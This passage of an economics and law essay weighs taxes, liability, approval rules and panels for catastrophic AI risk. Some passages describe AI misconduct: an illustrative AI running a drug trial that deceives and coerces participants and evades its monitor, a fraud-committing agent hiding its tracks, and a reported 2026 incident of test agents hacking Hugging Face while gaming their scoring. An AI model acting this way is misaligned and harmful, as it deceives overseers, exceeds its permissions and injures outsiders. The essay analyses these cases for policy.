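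### What removing the risk is worth

Economists have made more headway by taking the risk as given and asking what eliminating it would be worth. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little under 6% of GDP per head, which Jones rounds to 5%. The 1% is cautious by the field's standards. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

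Jones uses COVID-19 as his benchmark rather than climate change. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. But the benchmark suits his method, because he is valuing a one-off risk of death to people alive today, whereas the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is spread over centuries and falls mostly on people not yet born.

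Paying $100,000 makes sense only if the money removes the whole risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, and the danger arriving after ten years, he calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year.

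He then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Giving future generations as much weight as a population the size of today's raised the average to 18.4%.

These figures are too high, even on Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs more than a year and a half of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. The removable part of the risk is half of 1%, and removing all of it would be worth $50,000. His equation seems to set the benefit of ten years' spending against the loss of only one year's consumption. Counting all ten years has about the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten, so 15.8% would be right for a risk of around 10%,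 not 1%. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend would be nothing. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' 5% or 10% can still justify a great deal of spending, but it is no longer true that almost any plausible risk would justify it. Jones marked this version, dated January 2025, as preliminary, but in the abstract of the published chapter he still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

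Other economists questioned the inputs when Jones presented the paper at a conference. Gans, an economist who was there, reports that Judith Chevalier calculated that governments' spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $750,000 per life. At that value, removing a 1% risk is worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000. Her figure reflects what governments actually spend, which may be too little. Gans adds that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down drastically. If he is right, nobody yet knows how to buy the risk reduction that Jones assumes a year's GDP could buy.

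### Cost-benefit analysis without the far future

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid Jones's difficulty by costing a particular list of measures. Longtermists commonly argue that the survival of a vast number of future people should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley object that most voters do not care that much about people who may never exist, so a democracy could not base its policy on that premise. They set out to show that the policy can be justified without it.

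They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they judge that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
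2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the highest rate and the longest delay, this comes to $646 billion.

The programme's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion, and about 80% of them go to Americans already alive. On assumptions that the two authors consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They also note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its social cost of carbon, and suggest there is a case for doing the same here, which would multiply the number of lives counted as saved by more than 27.

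The discount rate matters much less here than it does for carbon, because ten years of discounting only halves the benefit, even at 7%. The result depends instead on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is the authors' judgement. For pandemics, they can support that judgement with historical data. COVID-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century, so it is worth paying up to $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.2 points. There is no such data for AI. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending, and most of the rest is for defence against pandemics.

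Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in Australia's government, presented this literature to the public in a May 2026 lecture at the University of Tasmania. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh calls extinction "the last externality". In his account, the risk depends on the stock of dangerous capability and the stock of defences against it. He argues that companies build too much capability and too little defence because defence mostly helps other people, including rivals, foreigners and people not yet born, who cannot vote or sue. Governments leave each other to pay for safety, much as they do in climate negotiations.

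Leigh makes the externality argument in its fullest form but doesn't arrive at a tax. He asks governments to consider a new technology's effect on the yearly chance of extinction alongside its effect on growth, and he says his analysis leads to a set of priorities rather than a single policy. His stock of dangerous capability corresponds to the concentration of carbon dioxide in a climate model, but it has no unit. He also repeats Jones's average of more than 8% of GDP, which has the flaw described above.

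### A price per researcher

A social cost of AI would be a different kind of number from any of these. Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by comparing the world with and without an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Jones compares worlds that have the same amount of AI but spend different amounts on safety. His $100,000 is like the sum a town would pay to be safe from flooding, which is no help in deciding what to charge for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Jones recognizes this gap, and ends by saying that AI companies' actions clearly have huge externalities and asking, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

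An internet forum post makes a rough attempt at a price per unit, with the AI researcher as the unit, in order to offset the harm of AI work as some people offset their flights. It starts from a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that an extra $10 million of funding could solve 1% of the problem. At that rate, $1 billion would solve all of it. The post divides that sum among the world's roughly 20,000 AI researchers and arrives at a tax of $45,000 for each researcher hired per year.

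Dividing $1 billion among 20,000 researchers actually gives $50,000 each. A bigger mistake is treating this as an annual charge, because the $1 billion was a single payment for the whole problem. Each researcher would owe $50,000 once, unless the problem came back every year. The estimate also assumes that the hundredth $10 million does as much good as the first. And it measures the cost of cleaning up the harm, while a Pigouvian tax should equal the harm itself. Jones's method gives a sense of how far apart those are. At $100,000 for each of 330 million Americans, the harm would be $33 trillion, or $1.65 billion per researcher. If $1 billion really could end the danger, the sensible policy would be to raise that sum and not worry about the tax rate. Jones assumed that spending a whole year's GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk.

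Both figures per researcher are also averages, but the tax should be based on the harm done by one more researcher, which might be close to nothing if 20,000 others are doing the same work.

No better estimate of the catastrophic risk from one more unit of AI activity seems to have appeared since. Bornstein and Bedi mention a tax on FLOP as one of several options but put no price on the danger of a FLOP. Faivre and Cen describe recent work by Falk and Tsoukalas that argues for a Pigouvian tax on automation, but the harm it addresses is the spending that other businesses lose when companies replace their workers.

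### Risk as a kind of pollution

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* borrows its economics from research on pollution. Pollution often rises while a country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. An early version of the paper credits a 1998 paper by Nancy Stokey with one explanation. As people grow richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, so they are willing to give up more consumption for clean air. Aschenbrenner found that existential risk may follow the same curve. Today's world would then be near the top of it, with technology advanced enough to destroy civilisation but too little wealth for people to want to spend much on preventing that.

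Borrowing the method used for carbon can lead to a case for faster growth, which advocates of carbon-style taxes might not expect. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stopping growth isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. If that technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, a world that stops growing and keeps that risk for a thousand years has only a 37% chance of surviving them. A world that grows faster, doubles the risk for 50 years, and then becomes rich enough to remove it has a 90% chance. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

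In their model, though, a planner acting for everybody decides how much to spend on safety, whereas the case for a tax assumes there is no such planner. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also caution that growing wealth should eventually reduce the risk unless something like a lack of coordination prevents it. They come closest to writing down a damage function. In one version of their model, the chance of extinction at any moment rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of risk. This risk depends on everything the economy consumes, and they chose the logarithmic form because it was more conservative than the alternative, not because data supported it. They nevertheless conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety.

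### Can anyone supply the probability?

All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, or of preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has an estimate reliable enough to use. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid they have never seen, because physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they strike. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ enormously. The paper's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The last column below applies Jones's multiplication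 to the participants' answers.

| Forecasters | Chance of extinction by AI before 2100 | Worth of removing it, per person |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | $1.2 million |
| AI experts, median | 3% | $300,000 |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | $25,000 |
| Expert forecasters, upper quartile | 1% | $100,000 |
| Expert forecasters, median | 0.38% | $38,000 |
| Expert forecasters, lower quartile | close to zero | close to nothing |

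A good track record does not show whether to believe a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold throughout a career without anyone noticing.

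Official values for carbon have varied just as widely, but anyone can trace most of the gap to a few stated choices, such as the discount rate, and argue about those. The forecasters in the tournament gave reasons too, but few used a quantitative model, and few changed their minds even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other. Averaging their answers wouldn't help much if people who already fear AI are more likely to forecast its dangers, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

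A reader of their essay raised another difficulty with the comparison to carbon. An economist can describe a world without climate policy, because a company that faces no penalty has no reason to care about its emissions. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells, so companies would do some safety work under any policy. Jones's starting risk, the 1% that applies if nobody spends anything on safety, therefore describes a world that could hardly exist. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a government can still ask what its own spending would add to what companies already do, as Shulman and Thornley did.

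Another reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects to people who treat the risk as zero until convinced otherwise, when they could as easily treat AI as risky until convinced that it is safe. Leigh argues similarly, on the grounds that nobody can learn from an extinction and try again.

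Doing nothing also implies an estimate of how much a programme would reduce the risk, which can be roughly calculated from Shulman and Thornley's figures. They value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade at $646 billion, so their $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 points. A government that turns it down on cost-benefit grounds is assuming that it has less than a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a global catastrophe that decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof is not equal, because a state that wants to restrict what people may build owes them a justification they could accept, and a guess is not enough. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

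That answer is weakest against spending on laboratory safety, stronger against a ban, and strongest against a tax on each unit. A government can approve the $400 billion programme if it is confident that the benefit is above the break-even point, and it may still be confident of that despite wide disagreement. To set a Pigouvian tax, it needs a specific figure for the probability, because the right rate is proportional to it. The rate would be 48 times higher at the AI experts' upper quartile than at their lower quartile.

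## The case for liability or approval rules in place of a tax

A Pigouvian tax on AI requires a price for the danger before any harm occurs, and nobody has a credible one. Some lawyers and economists who agree that AI companies impose risks on others would therefore drop the tax. The law professor Gabriel Weil would let injured people sue the companies, so that courts set the price after harm occurs. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would have a regulator order tests of risky systems and then decide whether to approve them for public use.

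### Why Weil prefers lawsuits

Weil came to AI from climate policy. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Daniel Filan that he used to advocate a carbon tax and is still a fan of Pigouvian taxes in general. A tax suits carbon dioxide better than lawsuits do, because every tonne does the same damage and a flood victim would more or less have to sue the whole world.

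Weil thinks both points are reversed for AI. Two companies could train systems of the same size, one with far more care, and a tax on size would charge them equally. But when an AI system injures somebody, the injury can usually be traced to a particular system, and the victim can sue the company that built it. Researchers call the extra cost of building a system that reliably does what people want the "alignment tax". Weil hopes liability would act as a "misalignment tax" larger than that cost. He says a tax might work well if officials could measure a system's danger at release, but then they could also simply decide whether to allow the release.

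Lawsuits of this kind come under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts. The usual standard is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI companies, asking only whether they followed established safety practices. Since nobody has established how to make a highly capable system safe, a company could follow every established practice and still release a very dangerous system.

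Weil would therefore apply strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if the defendant took reasonable care. American courts already impose it for unusual activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. A company that has to pay even if it was careful has a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires, or to wait six months for better safety tools.

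### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone would not cover the largest risks. Insurance policies now top out at about $10 billion, Weil told Filan, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. A company that did much more harm than that would go bankrupt and leave most of its victims unpaid, and after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm suffered, when an AI system causes an accident that the company can pay for but that apparently could easily have been much worse.

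In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a simpler AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. If the jury also finds that releasing this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000, and the company would pay $2.01 billion in total.

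The award makes the company bear the full $2 billion risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, a company deciding whether to release the system would expect to pay an average of $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. A court could correct this by multiplying the award by ten, but $20 billion is twice what an insurer will cover. Weil also mentions a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, those risks come to $1 billion and $80 billion, so the second would exceed the insurance limit without any multiplying.

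The size of the award would also depend on whether the precautions that could have prevented the accident would have made a catastrophe less likely too. Otherwise companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Weil would back this up by requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their systems become more capable of harm. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money from investors to insure itself could not release its system. Companies would therefore pay for the risk from the day of release, not only after an accident. Weil admits that the requirement is partly regulation.

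### What American law would have to change

Strict liability would be the easier change. Weil thinks courts could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, though he expects they would need some persuasion. But another law professor, Ramakrishnan, notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under the latest version of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. The case for adding AI to the list therefore weakens as more companies build powerful models.

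Punitive damages are a bigger problem. Plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, but Weil wants the awards to be available even when the company was careful. The Supreme Court has also said that, under the US Constitution, few awards well beyond nine times the compensation will be acceptable, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil told Filan not to expect the courts to make this change. He notes that they ignored a related reform proposed decades ago by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is.

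Legislators could change the rules before the first accident, and companies that expect to pay will be more careful whether or not anyone ever sues them. Weil helped design a bill that would do this, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it makes its money by defrauding strangers and covers its tracks. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer had neglected a specific precaution that would have prevented the fraud. Under the bill, the original developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

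### Bankruptcy and the case for regulation

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). By his account, they see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules, because it copes badly with very large harms and changes slowly, and because strict liability might hinder innovation. He answers that punitive damages can deal with the large harms and that legislation can change tort law faster. He argues that strict liability would discourage only systems whose risks outweigh their benefits, and that governments can separately subsidise any benefits to outsiders. Regulators would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information, and a company that has complied with a rule has little reason to go beyond it.

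The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power, has also been suggested as a model. It limited how much nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. Weil thinks this makes sense only for a technology that engineers know how to make safe. Nobody could write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants the companies and their insurers to bear the most extreme risks.

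Ramakrishnan has moved further from Weil since then. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the government should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that rules to prevent harm before it happens were urgently needed. He still wants tort law alongside them, but with negligence rather than strict liability as its main rule.

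One of his reasons is bankruptcy. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could do $200 billion of damage, and who can choose between three safety programmes. The table uses his figures for the programmes, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
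|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the developer can lose only $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic programme is cheapest for it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the court regards the advanced programme as reasonable care, that programme costs the developer $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. On these figures, negligence leads to more safety than strict liability.

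Ramakrishnan claims that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On his own figures, that incentive is too weak, because the programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves the developer at most an expected loss of $50 million. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk being held liable. Under strict liability, the comprehensive programme is the cheapest choice only for a developer with at least $37.5 billion to lose. The largest AI companies have that much, but a start-up would need insurance for most of it, which is almost four times the size of the biggest policies.

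A developer that already faces bankruptcy from a lawsuit can also become more reckless. It has little left to lose, so it might race ahead in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability could have this effect.

He also worries that lawsuits will discourage companies from looking for danger. A company's own research can help a plaintiff prove that its system caused the harm and that it knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because the award would depend on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If the drug trial company had a memo that put this chance at 0.2%, the memo could cost it $2 billion in damages. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but he doubts that this would be enough. Society relies heavily on AI companies to discover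 the risks, so he wants the law to require them to investigate and to give outsiders the power to check their work.

Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's view that courts judging negligence won't question whether a developer should have released a system at all. He points to a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable care.

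### Optimists, missing accidents and rivals

Even a company with plenty to lose may not worry about liability if its managers think the danger is imaginary. When Filan raised this objection, Weil accepted that liability alone would have little effect on a company such as Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. This is the main reason for compulsory insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risks it covers, so it should be more cautious than the developer. Filan replied that insurers might not know what to look for either. Weil answered that any public policy has to rest on some estimate of the risk, and that regulators would also have to know what to do about it. Liability would not help if everyone had good reason to believe a system was safe and it killed them anyway, and Weil thinks only a ban would prevent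 that.

Liability is harder to apply to a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it, because nobody can sue in time. Weil concedes that his proposal would work badly if companies were confident that such accidents were unlikely. The most dangerous kind of system might behave well, giving no warning, until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He sees no strong reasons to expect this. A system with narrow goals, a short time horizon or a poor grasp of its situation might misbehave early and get caught, as in the clinical trial. For liability to work, companies also need only believe that an accident is likely enough to be worth avoiding.

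Courts cannot hold a company liable for harm it causes by putting pressure on another company. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model for anyone to download, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by hurrying out a system that injures people. No court would hold Meta liable. Weil suggests regulating the publication of models directly, and perhaps exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down, as Miller proposed. He would also like countries, especially the United States and China, to enforce each other's court judgments, although he admits that this may not be feasible. All of these measures would supplement tort law, so his own remedy does not address the race between companies, the part of the problem least like a polluting factory.

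### Tracing the harm in practice

Weil's preference for lawsuits over a tax depends on victims being able to identify who harmed them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had found by 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible.

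That supports Weil. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If they had been 700 factories, Hugging Face would have had 700 possible defendants, but OpenAI was running all the agents. However, the attribution came from OpenAI, and it would probably have taken longer if the agents had been running on a model that anyone could download. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can keep records when people use a model through its own servers. Once it has published the model, victims may be unable to show that a criminal used that model rather than another. He argues that under strict liability, a developer could reduce its legal risk by choosing the more dangerous way to release a model.

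Hugging Face was the direct victim of the breach and knows whom to sue, but it may have commercial reasons not to. Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of the chips it uses, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach the same month (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but an inquiry does not compensate the victim.

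A jury would also have difficulty deciding on Weil's punitive damages in this case. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that such a narrow aim posed little risk of a catastrophe, while the other side could point out that hundreds of agents had worked together to attack an outside company. The jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these facts.

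Product liability might not apply, because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was using the agents internally. Negligence has no such limit, and Ramakrishnan cites harm from systems that escape their testing environment as one reason to prefer it. The strict liability Weil proposes would cover training as well as release, so it could also apply to these cases.

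Victims who know which system was involved can also face a dispute about its role in the harm. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI has replied that it tested the model thoroughly and that he was already mentally ill. Courts often settle such disputes, and they have sometimes relaxed the standard of proof, most notably for people who developed cancer from asbestos and could not show which manufacturer's product was to blame.

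### Why a tax fails when developers are optimists

Guerreiro and colleagues start from the disagreement that Filan raised. In their model, every household would like to use a developer's AI system, but each copy in use does some harm to everyone. The developer may expect less harm than the rest of society does. It can first release the system to everybody or to a limited number of testers, whose use may reveal how harmful it is. Later it decides whether to release the system fully or withdraw it.

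Suppose a community has 99 households and one developer of an AI system. Each household would pay $100 for a copy, and society expects each copy to do $1.50 of harm to each of the 100 members. A copy is worth $100 to its buyer but does $150 of expected harm, so nobody should have one. Without a tax, the developer sells copies anyway, because it earns $100 on each and bears only $1.50 of the harm.

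The government could instead charge the developer for the harm to the households after it happens. This is an ex-post tax, and it amounts to full liability. A developer that also expects $1.50 of harm per person would expect to pay 99 × $1.50, or $148.50, and would not sell. A developer that expects only $0.50 per person would expect to pay $49.50. After subtracting its own $0.50 of harm, it would still expect to be $50 better off, so it would sell. Full liability therefore does not stop an optimistic developer, even if the courts make no mistakes and the developer can afford to pay.

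A tax at the time of sale, based on what the regulator expects, solves this part of the problem. The developer owes $148.50 a copy whatever it believes, so it doesn't sell. The regulator doesn't need that figure to decide whether the system should be sold. It can charge nothing if it expects the system to do more good than harm, and the full sale price otherwise, which is hardly different from approving or rejecting the system.

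The tax fails at the testing stage. Adding testers makes the test more likely to reveal something, but also increases the harm in the meantime. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it wants a larger test than is best for society. To correct this exactly, the regulator would have to charge each developer according to its optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. Asking developers would not help, because optimists would owe more and so would claim to be worried.

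In the model, the chance that a test on m people reveals the harm is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people that makes it certain. Where the risk is high enough to call for a test, its best size is:

m = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Λ compares the expected future benefit of learning about the system with the expected net harm of giving it to one more tester now. Suppose there are a million households (N), κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5. If society's Λ is 0.01, the best test has 2,500 people and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer whose Λ is 0.02 would choose 10,000 people. A single tax rate for all developers would leave some tests too big and others too small.

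The regulator can get around this by setting the number of testers itself. It allows immediate release if it considers the risk low, and otherwise permits a test on at most 2,500 people. Every developer in the model wants at least that many, so they all use the full allowance. After the test, the regulator either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. It never needs to know what the developer believes. The rule also works if the developer could not afford to pay for the damage. Charging for harm afterwards fails in that case, even when everyone agrees about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues cite as precedents Britain's financial regulator, which has let companies try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and similar government trials of self-driving cars.

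The model treats society's expectations as correct. If the optimistic developer in the example was right about the $0.50, each copy was worth $50 more than the harm it did, and a regulator that kept it off the market made people worse off. The model also assumes that a small test does little harm and that withdrawing the system ends the harm. These assumptions are reasonable for social media that polarises its users, one of the paper's examples, but much less so for a system that might escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test run by others.

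### What a jury and a regulator would have to know

A jury in one of Weil's cases has to estimate the risk, because the award is proportional to it. If the jury in the clinical trial had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $20 billion. At 0.02% they would have been $200 million. A tenfold error is plausible because the estimates from the middle half of the AI experts in the forecasting tournament differed by a factor of 48. Weil told Filan that such errors matter little as long as juries are not biased in one direction, since companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so bankruptcy would reduce payments on awards that are too high without raising those that are too low. The average payment would therefore be too low even with unbiased juries.

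A regulator deciding whether to approve a system doesn't need such a precise figure. In the example with 100 people, it only has to judge whether the harm from each copy is above or below $1 per person. Choosing the size of the test is harder, because the best size depends on the expected harm and on how much a test is likely to reveal. The regulator must also make these decisions for every risky system, whereas a jury considers only those that have already hurt someone. Guerreiro and colleagues say this would take large public investment in computing and expertise.

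Weil objects to approval rules because they rely on officials to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree, and because they give a company little reason to keep improving an AI system after approval. A jury also sees how a system failed, whereas a system like the one in his clinical trial example, which deceived its monitoring software, might pass a regulator's test.

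He suggested to Filan that the regulator estimate only the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to insure against that amount. An insurer would then estimate how likely that harm was, and the developer would decide whether the system was worth the premium. The government would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before the release. But for a worst case of $1 trillion, the developer would need a policy a hundred times larger than the biggest that insurers now write.

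## The case for copying climate panels and treaties, and the case against

Taxes, permits, lawsuits and approval rules depend on national laws, which do not bind developers abroad. Governments faced the same problem with climate change and responded with a scientific panel, a yearly conference and treaties, and people worried about AI now want to copy all three. The panel is widely respected, but the conferences took two decades to produce a global agreement on emissions, and the most successful treaty dealt with the ozone layer rather than carbon dioxide.

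### A scientific panel

Two United Nations (UN) agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors, mostly academics who volunteer their time, review published research and report how far scientists agree and how sure they are. The panel does no research of its own. More than 700 authors worked on the last round of reports, which ran from 2015 to 2023. Officials from the member governments must approve the summary of each report line by line before the panel publishes it.

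This approval slows the work and lets a reluctant government insist on vaguer wording. In return, governments endorse the science, but they can still dispute it later. In 2021 American officials accepted a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". In 2025 Clark, the White House official who told agencies to stop pricing emissions, cited doubt about whether those emissions change the climate at all.

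AI already has two similar bodies. The 30 nations at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*. A group of 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it in January 2025. An update followed that October, and a second edition in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser for the new edition, but that its authors had full discretion over the content.

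The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. Like the IPCC, the panel has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which governments discussed in Geneva the following week. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

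| | IPCC, last round | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | more than 700 | 96 in 2025, more than 100 in 2026 | 40 |
| Pace | about eight years for a full set | about a year per edition | preliminary report four months after its first meeting |
| Who settles the wording | governments, for the summaries | the authors | the members |

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The UN panel's members cite a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double 14 to 24 times during one eight-year IPCC round, and up to three times between yearly reports. The members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The panel therefore publishes short briefs between its main reports, the first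 of which came out in September 2026.

A panel can describe a disagreement among experts without being able to settle it. According to the 2025 safety report, some experts think the gravest risks are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. AI researchers also have less access to what they study than climate scientists do. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide on a mountaintop without a coal company's permission, but a few companies hold the most capable AI systems, and outsiders can examine unreleased ones only if those companies let them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has therefore encouraged experts from the leading laboratories to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

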